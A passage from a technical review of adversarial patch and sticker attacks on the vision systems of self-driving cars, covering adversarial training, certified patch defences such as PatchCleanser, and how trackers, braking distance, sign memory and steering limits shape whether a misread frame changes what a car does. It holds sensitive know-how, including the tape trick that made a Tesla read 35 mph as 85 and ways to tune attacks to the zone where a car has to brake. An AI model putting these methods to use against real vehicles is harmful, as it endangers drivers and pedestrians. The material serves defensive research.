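| Total weight under the sticker | 0.96 | 10 |
| Largest drop under PGD at 8/255 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Largest drop from the sticker | 0.48 | 5 |

The sticker fools only the classifier with concentrated weights, but PGD gives the same result for both. Training against a small ℓ∞ budget favours a low total weight but doesn't spread it out. It may even concentrate the weight, because a penalty on the sum of absolute weights tends to push most of them to zero and leave a few large ones. That might partly explain the poor results on faces, but deep networks are more complicated and Wu's group didn't test this.

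In a deep network, PGD training makes the output less sensitive to pixel changes only within the budget around each training image. A sticker changes the image by far more than that budget allows, and the output may change sharply outside the budget.

Training for robustness within a pixel budget can also give some protection against stickers. If training halves every weight and the original picture still scores 1, the most a sticker can change the score also halves, from 5 to 2.5 in the concentrated case. A change of 2.5 still fools the classifier, but a fainter sticker that used to work may now fail.

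### Better results with detectors

Later work on detectors found that more of the robustness within a pixel budget carried over to physical attacks. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested person detectors against three earlier attacks that use printable patterns. AdvPatch hides a person with a single patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for clothing that covers most of the body.

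The table gives average precision from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the detector resisted the attack better. "Pixel budget" is a training method from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023). It starts from an adversarially trained backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. PBCAT, proposed by Li's group, adds patches to the training.

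| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Pixel budget | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Pixel budget | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Pixel budget | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
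| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

On Faster R-CNN, training against faint changes within a pixel budget helped against all three attacks, although it wasn't designed for them. Li's group also tried ten defences that other researchers had built against patches, and none scored above 6 against either clothing pattern. But the benefit of pixel-budget training depended on the detector and the training method. It made FCOS much worse against AdvPatch and gave DN-DETR no protection against the clothing. On Faster R-CNN, an older pixel-budget method scored only 1.4 against AdvTexture.

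PBCAT trains a detector on two perturbations at once: a patch on some of the objects, which can change values by up to 64/255, and faint noise of up to 4/255 over the whole image. A detector that Li's group trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the ordinary detector. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8. The rest of the gain came from dividing each patch into 64 squares and keeping only the half of them with the largest gradients.

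This is good evidence that small perturbations have some use against physical attacks. The group attributes this to the noise reaching every part of the image while leaving the objects recognisable. Training on larger patches made the detector less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of each object for it to learn from.

Nearly all of these results come from digital tests. Li's group also ran the PBCAT detector on four videos of people wearing the real clothing and reported that it detected them in most frames, but gave no rates. For road signs, *REAP* (2022) found that adversarially trained detectors resisted patches ten inches square well. Even patches computed separately for each image succeeded only 3% of the time, and the researchers tentatively concluded that the robustness was real.

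There is less evidence about vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains under perturbations of 8/255, but this provides little evidence about stickers. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that many of these systems use to process images, under natural variation in the pictures. A version trained to resist pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. This test didn't involve stickers either, but the result is a reason not to treat pixel robustness as general robustness.

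### Running PGD inside a rectangle

Wu's group kept PGD and changed the set of perturbations it searches. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker can place one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the picture and fill it with any colours. Running PGD at every possible position would take too long, so the program chooses the position first. For each training picture, it goes through these steps:

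1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, two pixels at a time for signs, and computes the loss at each position.
2. It fixes the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. It runs PGD on the values inside the rectangle, for example for 30 steps of 8/255. Each value can move by half the full range, which is enough to reach any colour from mid-grey.
4. It trains the network on the resulting picture, as in ordinary adversarial training.

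With x′ for the picture with the grey rectangle and R for a grid of ones inside the rectangle and zeros elsewhere, the PGD step is

δ ← Π( δ + α · R · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′ + δ, y)) )

Apart from the grey rectangle, the attack differs from ordinary PGD only in R and the much larger limit. It may miss the most damaging rectangle, because the best position for a grey rectangle isn't always the best for a coloured one. A faster version computes the gradient once on the original picture and tries the grey rectangle only where the gradient is largest.

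For signs, the rectangle was a 7 × 7 square, about 5% of the picture. Accuracy on stop signs under 1,000 steps of the sticker attack rose to 90.5%, or 84% with the faster search. Without an attack, accuracy on the full set of signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%, or 95.8% with the faster search. The 90.5% was the best result from sixteen combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps, and the worst, 71%, was still better than smoothing.

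These networks had trained on single rectangles, but their protection extended to stop signs with several separate stickers, a pattern absent from their training. The test kept the stickers in the positions that Eykholt's group had chosen for an undefended network, so an attacker who looked for new positions on each defended network might do better.

The next table gives accuracy under the square patch for larger patch sizes.

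| Pictures | Training | Patch covers 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Ordinary | 58.6% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs | PGD | 70.2% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Signs | Rectangles | 88.4% | 72.3% | 58.7% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces | PGD | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Faces | Rectangles | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

The face network had trained on rectangles that covered about 10% of the picture. It still did well when the patch covered about 20%, but its accuracy collapsed at 25%. Rectangle training lowered clean accuracy on faces by at most about one and a half points.

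Rectangle training didn't protect the face network against faint changes. Under PGD at 4/255, the network in the last row of the table got 1.1% of the faces right, slightly less than the ordinary network's 1.7%. It would fail a standard robustness test, although it resists nearly all patches that cover a tenth of the picture. On signs, rectangle training gave some protection, with 42.8% accuracy at 8/255 against 24.7% for the ordinary network. A model's score under PGD therefore doesn't show whether it can resist stickers.

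### A guarantee against one patch

A better attack could still lower any of these accuracy figures. Certified patch defences instead come with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The best known is *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), which works with any image classifier.

The method tries to cover the patch with blank squares, called masks. Since the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the masks are placed at regular intervals so that at least one covers it completely. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32 × 32 picture, masks that start at most five pixels apart must be nine pixels wide. Six positions in each direction are enough, which makes 36 masks.

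The program then classifies the picture in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the result. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they don't, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn on top of it. If all of these new answers match the answer under the original mask alone, it returns that answer.

If no answer passes the second round, the program returns the most common answer from the first.

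The proof requires the classifier to give the correct answer on the unaltered picture under every pair of masks, which an evaluator can check. With 36 masks this means 666 combinations, including each mask on its own. If the condition holds and an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask, M, covers the patch completely. With M in place, the picture is identical to the unaltered picture with the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct answer, and it still does when the program adds a second mask.

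The program can't return a wrong answer in the first round, because all 36 answers would have to agree and the answer under M is correct. It can't return one in the second round either, because one of the added masks is M, which brings back the correct answer and breaks the agreement. Nor can it return a wrong answer by choosing the most common one. If the most common answer were wrong, the answer under M would differ from it, so the program would have tested M in the second round. Every answer with M in place is correct, so the program would already have returned the correct answer.

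The proof holds for every position and colouring of the patch, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Using a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang's group certified 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier method had certified 26.0%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.9%, about a point below the same classifier without the defence. For a patch covering a quarter of the picture, the certified share fell to 20.5%.

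The method is slow because it uses many masks. Each ImageNet picture took about 0.67 seconds on one graphics card, and a car at 40 km/h travels more than seven metres in that time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but also reduced the certified share to 44.3%.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% for the same patch size and type of classifier, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and use only one round of masking. Their masks overlap so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. PatchCleanser's figure has a complete proof, but CertMask's proofs show only that the masks cover the patch often enough, not that this rule always picks the correct label. If one more masked picture gets the correct label despite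 the patch, that label appears seven times and the program returns the most common answer, which may be wrong.

Traffic signs are harder to certify than ImageNet pictures. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, it could certify only 1.7% of the pictures for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. The small network misclassified about 3% of the pictures when a mask was near the edge, but 50–59% with each of the four central masks, which hid the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. A 30 speed-limit sign looks the same as an 80 when a mask covers the digits, and the method certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

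Saxena's group then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%. For the larger network, accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence in place fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still holds because only the classifier's training has changed. The group used 2,000 test pictures and trained each network once, so the exact figures may change with more pictures or training runs.

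### What the guarantee leaves out

PatchCleanser's main results assume a single square patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang's group certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. Allowing any rectangle covering up to 1%, instead of only squares, lowered the certified share from 68.2% to 49.8%. The stickers on Eykholt's stop sign were several separate rectangles, so a guarantee for one small square doesn't cover them.

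The defender also has to know the size of the largest possible patch in advance. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the picture, 2.4% of the area is a square about nine centimetres wide. An attacker can use a bigger sticker, and the proof then no longer applies. Assuming a larger patch is safer, but it requires larger masks and lowers the certified share.

Certifying a test set is also different from certifying what a camera sees on the road. The evaluator checks the 666 combinations on an unaltered picture with a known label, but a car has no known label and can't assume its picture is unaltered. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that replacing the known label with the classifier's own answer doesn't solve this. If a patch has fooled the classifier, its answer is wrong, but its answer under the mask that covers the patch is correct. The two disagree, so the check fails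 even when PatchCleanser would return the correct label. MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks at once, and can certify patched versions of 35.1% of ImageNet pictures when the patch is 16 pixels wide.

A weaker kind of defence only raises an alarm when the answers under different masks disagree. Xiang's group measured a certified share of up to 74.3% for one such method, Minority Reports. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, and a driverless car still has to decide what to do.

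PatchCleanser protects a classifier that gives one label to a picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that list several objects, but driving also requires locating each object, which is what detectors do. According to Li and colleagues, certified defences for detectors so far work only against very small perturbations and are slow to run.

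## From a misread frame to what the vehicle does

An attack has frame-level success if it fools a detector in a single camera image. It has system-level success only if it changes what the vehicle displays or does, for example by making it drive through a stop sign. Several stages usually lie between the detector and the vehicle's response, and each can stop an error or pass it on. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Some vehicles also store detected signs, use a map, or have sensors other than cameras.

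### Tracking

Detectors make occasional mistakes, so a tracker starts following an object only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, use the recommended values for a camera that takes 30 frames per second, H = 6 and R = 60. (This is a different Jia and Lu from the team that attacked Chinese road signs in 2022.) With these values, a hiding attack has to work in every frame for two seconds. The group found that fooling the detector in 98% of frames was not enough. If each frame were an independent trial, such an attack would work for 60 frames in a row only 30% of the time.

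That result depends heavily on R. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, both of which drop an object much sooner. The last two columns below show the chance that an attack that works in 90% of frames fools the tracker over one stretch of the required length, again treating frames as independent.

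| Settings | H | R | Hiding a real object | Adding a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 6 | 60 | 0.2% | 53% |
| A research tracker | 4 | 40 | 1.5% | 66% |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 53% | 66% |
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 59% | 73% |

In every row, adding an object is easier than hiding one, because all of these trackers take less time to start tracking an object than to stop.

A tracker can also make an attack more damaging. Jia's group designed a patch that erases the detector's box around a car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the new box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the real car may be too far from its predicted position for the tracker to match the two. The false track then continues for up to R frames, and the tracker does not track the real car until the detector has found it H times.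 On 20 driving clips, three altered frames were nearly always enough, while erasing the box without creating a shifted one for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. The group tested this only on recorded video. A printed patch would have to produce a precisely shifted box at the right moment.

### Braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether missed detections of a stop sign would keep a car from stopping. They filmed printed stop signs from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch. They then made a driving simulator drop detections of the sign as often as the detector had missed it in each stretch. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The five combinations of published attack and detector succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but none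 made the car cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The attacks worked in the wrong places. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, that is about 10, 15 and 20 metres for the three speeds. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep it hidden until the car is closer than this. Most of the attacks did best when the sign was far away and small. For instance, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues on the YOLO v3 detector left the sign visible in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so a car at 30 mph noticed it just in time.

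Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking distance. Earlier attackers who used expectation over transformation had sampled the sign's possible sizes evenly. But when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large, and a width of s pixels occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/s². The group sampled sizes in that proportion, using only those that occur between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector recognizes an ordinary sign. The table shows the effect on Jia's 2022 attack against YOLO v5.

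| Distance to the sign | Frames fooled, original | Frames fooled, redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

Over all distances, frame-level success rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. But at 35 mph, where the car has to start braking about 20 metres away, the share of runs in which it crossed the stop line rose from zero to 100%. At 30 mph it rose to 80%. At 25 mph the car stopped every time, because it could wait to brake until the last 10 to 15 metres, where the attack hardly worked. A smoother pattern raised the crossing rate at 25 mph to 10%. Across all the attacks and speeds in the comparison, the redesign raised the crossing rate by about 70 percentage points.

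The original result of zero also depends on how hard the car brakes. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. At that braking rate, Jia's unmodified attack made the car drive through the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. An older attack, which hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt, made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

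The simulator may also understate the danger because it discarded each detection independently. On a real road, the light and viewing angle change little between frames, so misses probably occur in consecutive frames, and consecutive misses make a tracker more likely to drop the object.

### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on traffic sign recognition in real cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and labelled them C1 to C4 to keep the manufacturers anonymous. They chose three published hiding attacks: Zhao's, Jia's from 2022, and the version of Eykholt's stickers made for detectors. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built each attack against two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the resulting attacks on the cars.

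C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, each tested with six attack patterns, for 30 combinations. The group drove towards each sign three times per combination, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

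| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two percentages in the last row measure slightly different things. The original papers counted success against other research models, mostly frame by frame, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches in real cars. Even so, the original rates were a poor guide to the results in real cars. Jia's attack had the best record and had already fooled one commercial car of an undisclosed model, but it failed in all ten combinations tested.

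Both successful attacks involved the stop sign on C2, and each worked in all three runs. That is a small sample, but the success rate is well above what the original rates would suggest. C2 read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. A commercial system can therefore be more vulnerable than a research model to one attack and still resist another that looked stronger in the original results.

The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, including one added only to protect the anonymity of the other four, and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested.

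### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars' displays didn't always match what the cameras were detecting at that moment. A new speed limit, for example, appeared only once the car was halfway past the sign. To find out what the cars stored, they parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. They then drove past the sign's former position after 20, 40 or 60 seconds.

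C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, even when it was visible for one second and the car then waited for a minute, while C1 never did. A tracker typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds, so the three cars must use a different mechanism. The group calls it spatial memorization, in which the car stores the sign's type and location and discards them only after passing that location.

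This makes hiding a sign much harder. Divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car sees the sign in any one of them, it remembers it for the rest of the approach, so the attack has to succeed in all m. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, because the car remembers the false sign too. Suppose that an attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds in all m is x multiplied by itself m times. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)^m. The system-level success rates are therefore

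hiding: x^m

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five segments, the two rates are far apart:

| Success in each segment (x) | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack needs a per-frame success rate (x) of about 87%, while an appearing attack needs only 13%. Frame-level averages therefore overstate how well hiding attacks work on such cars and understate how well appearing attacks work.

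Real attacks work better at some distances than at others. If researchers have measured success rates f₁ to fₙ over n equal stretches of road, the hiding formula becomes

f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n), with m = d / (v · t)

where d is the length of the approach, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. The group recalculated the three attacks from printed stop signs filmed outdoors, over the last 30 metres. The first pair of columns is for the detectors the attacks were designed against, and the second is an average over six other detectors.

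| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, original detector | Recalculated | Frames fooled, other detectors | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Eykholt's attack fooled the original detector in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres, and that low rate makes the product small. The exact result depends on t, the time the car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 30 mph the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The 6.6% is an average over three speeds and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

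The same calculation raises the success rates of appearing attacks. Zhao's appearing attack fooled the original detector in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but its recalculated rate is 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. A more elaborate pattern that works both near and far raised one appearing attack's frame-level success rate by 22 percentage points. With memory taken into account, the improvement was less than two points, because the simpler version already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

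### How well the memory explains the failures

This memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 resisted all six attacks without it, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the research models for the attacks to carry over. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say finding the other causes would take further work.

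The formula also assumes that segments are independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker faces the same camera in the same light. If an attack works either for the whole approach or not at all, hiding and appearing both succeed at rate x, and memory makes no difference. The results on C2 look more like this. At 5 mph, the car took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, long enough to store a sign 22 times if storing it takes a second. An attack with an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each second would hide the sign on only about one approach in ten, but both successful attacks hid it three times out of three.

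Part of the conclusion holds even without independence. A hiding attack succeeds over the whole approach at most as often as it does in its worst segment, and an appearing attack succeeds at least as often as it does in its best. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always succeeds in the other. Its frame-level average is 50%, but with memory, it never hides a sign and always makes one appear.

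If the memory explanation is right, the slow speed also gave the cars far more chances to notice a sign than they would have in traffic. With x = 80% and one second per segment, the formula gives a hiding attack a 0.7% chance of success over 50 metres at 5 mph, but 44% at 30 mph. The low success rate on the roof may therefore understate how well the attacks would work on a street.

Even if the display shows the sign, the car might not stop for it. The recalculation counts an attack as a failure when the detector finds the sign only in the last few metres, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake.

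One later experiment fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested commercial cars by driving them past false signs ten times per scenario. The researchers moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. But this was a newer attack on different cars, and without a hiding attack on the same cars for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the success came from memory.

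When an attack makes a car mistake one sign for another, the outcome depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to work close to the sign. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Other sensors and maps

A second kind of sensor can catch a camera's error. A patch may hide a car from a camera, but a laser scanner (LiDAR) still measures the car's shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that this protection assumes an attacker can't fool all the sensors at once. They showed that the assumption can fail by 3D-printing an object whose shape hid it from both. Such an object is harder to make than a sticker, so combining sensors still makes an attack more difficult. It helps less with road signs, since a laser scanner can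 detect a sign but may not be able to read it.

A map can help there. If it records a limit of 35 mph, a camera reading of 85 is suspect. A map is less useful against a false temporary sign, because real roadworks also use signs that no map contains. Nor can maps explain why the attacks on the car-park roof failed, since the signs there were on no map. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera.

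### Steering

Cars that keep themselves in a lane also absorb errors by limiting how fast the steering can turn. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied OpenPilot's lane-centring function, which can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one misread frame produced a command to turn 90 degrees, the steering would move only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 45 mph, that would shift the car sideways by 0.3 millimetres.

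An attacker has to fool many frames in a row, and each success changes the next frame. Once the car has drifted left, its camera films the road from farther left. Sato's group designed a patch of dirt-like marks for the road surface and used a model of the car's motion to predict these changing views. The attack counted as a success if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. That takes a drift of 0.735 metres on a motorway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

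In 80 scenarios made from real driving recordings, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, taking less than a second on average. Modelling the car's motion made a large difference. With a 36-metre patch, the attack succeeded in every scenario, while ordinary expectation over transformation, which ignores how the car moves, succeeded in half. With a 12-metre patch, the rates were 66% and 0%.

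The group tested the remaining steps separately. On a printed road at 1:12 scale, with OpenPilot's own camera, the patch produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees, close to the intended 23.4. In a simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from every starting position. Finally, the group drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. For the attacked runs, the group put no patch on the road and instead fed the software false lane positions recorded in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. This last test shows what the car does once its lane model is wrong, but not that a full-size patch on a real road would make it wrong.

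It is also the best evidence on safety systems meant to catch such errors. The lane-departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same lane model as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never triggered, which Sato's group attributes to its cautious design, since according to Toyota's manual it brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. A backup can therefore repeat an error if it shares its input with the system it checks, and may act too late if it is designed to avoid false alarms.

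### The taped speed-limit sign

In the best-known test on a commercial car, a misread speed limit sign made the car accelerate. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the security company's researchers altered a 35 mph sign and tested it on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera. They started with four stickers designed to fool a research classifier and removed them one by one, until a strip of black tape about five centimetres long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car read 85.

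On those cars, the driver could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by pulling a lever twice. When the driver did this after passing the taped sign, no later stage blocked the 50 mph increase, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The test shows that a system-level attack needn't involve optimisation, but it is weak evidence about current cars. The trick seemed to work only when the driver first switched the function on. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera didn't appear to be vulnerable, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras in its newest models.

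### Letting the car react

Many driving models now use a single network to plan a path from camera images, so researchers can't follow errors through a separate detector and tracker. The simplest way to test these models is to add a patch to recorded drives. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several planners this way. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with too little time to avoid a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The car can't correct itself in a recording, but in a closed-loop test it can steer and brake, and each action changes the next camera images.

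Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, ran a closed-loop appearing attack in the CARLA driving simulator. They printed a red flower on pedestrians' T-shirts, altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. They used SimLingo because it was the only one of the 27 driving models they considered that stopped properly at real stop signs. They counted a success when the car came to a full stop because it reported a stop sign. Each figure is the number of successes in ten runs.

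| Pattern on the T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking beside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Altered flower | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two pedestrians each wore half of the picture, and the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with walking pairs and in none of 70 with standing pairs, including runs in which only one of the two wore half of a picture. The walking pairs moved at about the car's speed, so they stayed in view for longer, and the car had slowed down by the time it reached the junction.

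The evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered is much weaker. Five stops against three for the ordinary flower could easily be chance, and even five against one isn't statistically significant with ten runs each. The group had also removed a stop sign that is normally at the junction, and SimLingo sometimes reported one there even with no pedestrians in sight.

These results limit what we can conclude from the memory formula. A single pedestrian with the altered flower made SimLingo report more stop signs than one in plain clothes did, but the car never stopped. One brief false detection may be enough to fool a car that remembers signs, but a driving model without that kind of memory can recover from a brief error, so an attack that makes a false sign appear has to last.

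An attacker who can keep up with a car can make its misreading last. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) put a screen on the back of a simulated car driving ahead of the victim car. A camera beside the screen records how the victim responds, and a program changes the picture whenever the victim turns too little or too much. A self-driving car normally corrects small errors by constantly replanning, but here each new plan starts from another misleading image. On 34 of 39 simulated routes, the victim ended up at the attacker's chosen destination instead of its own. The researchers also tested the method on a small model car. The attack is far more demanding than putting up a sticker, because it needs a vehicle, a screen and a driving model at least similar to the victim's to practise on.

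Feedback can also absorb errors. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker sends false data to a car that shares sensor readings with others nearby, making a stopped vehicle seem to be outside the lane. The simulated victim used tracking, motion prediction and cruise control. It braked late in four of ten cases, and in the worst case it was 0.1 seconds from a collision. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that the closed-loop effect of an attack varied with the driving model and the type of accident. Some accidents became rarer under attack, because the car had already been driving badly and the attack replaced one failure with another. The size of an error in the planned path is therefore a poor guide to whether the car will crash.

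### Use outside research

All of these tests took place in simulators, on models or under researchers' control, so they provide little evidence about malicious use on public roads. McAfee's statements from 2020 are researchers' expectations rather than a count of incidents. The company called its own work "highly academic at this time", and Povolny, one of its researchers, told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use such an attack before there were truly autonomous vehicles.

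Povolny's condition no longer holds everywhere. Sun and colleagues note that Waymo and Baidu now run commercial robotaxi services, and that driverless trucks deliver freight in Texas. When the Tesla sped up in 2020, a driver was there to brake. An attack on a driverless car has to get past more sensors and often a detailed map, but if it succeeds, there is no driver to notice.

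## Why physical tests are hard to run and to interpret

Researchers mostly test attacks on vehicle perception with recorded data or in simulators. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only some include a physical test. Khan's group attributes this to cost, safety rules and the availability of equipment.

Testers also have less control as tests become more realistic. A researcher working with an image file can change the patch thousands of times and keep everything else fixed. On a road, the light changes between runs, and a commercial car may show only an icon on its display.

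| Test | What the tester controls | What is missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs | patch, sign, exact image | printer, real camera view of the patch, movement | computing time |
| Driving simulator | position, light, weather, traffic | real surfaces and cameras | building varied scenes |
| Scale model | pattern, lighting, track | real distances and speeds, a car's own software | a small vehicle and laboratory time |
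| Full-size research car or test track | route, speed, software | commercial software, and often the car's reaction | a vehicle, a safe site and staff |
| Production car | sign, speed, time of day | any view inside the software | a rented car and one drive per result |

### Patches pasted into photographs

*REAP* offers a careful version of the cheapest test. It is a public collection of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. A program finds four reference points on each sign, such as its corners, and uses them to tilt the patch to match. It then adjusts the patch to the light in the photograph:

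P′ = αP + β

P is a colour value in the patch, α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. The program estimates α and β by comparing the photographed sign with a clean drawing of it. For a sign in shade, α might be 0.5 and β 0.1, so white (1) becomes 0.6 and black (0) becomes 0.1. The benchmark's designers checked the results by eye and corrected mistakes by hand.

They also tested a simpler method, resembling much earlier work, in which a program pastes one clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table shows how often a patch ten inches square made a detector miss or misread a sign it had recognised without the patch. The attacker had full access to each detector.

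| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
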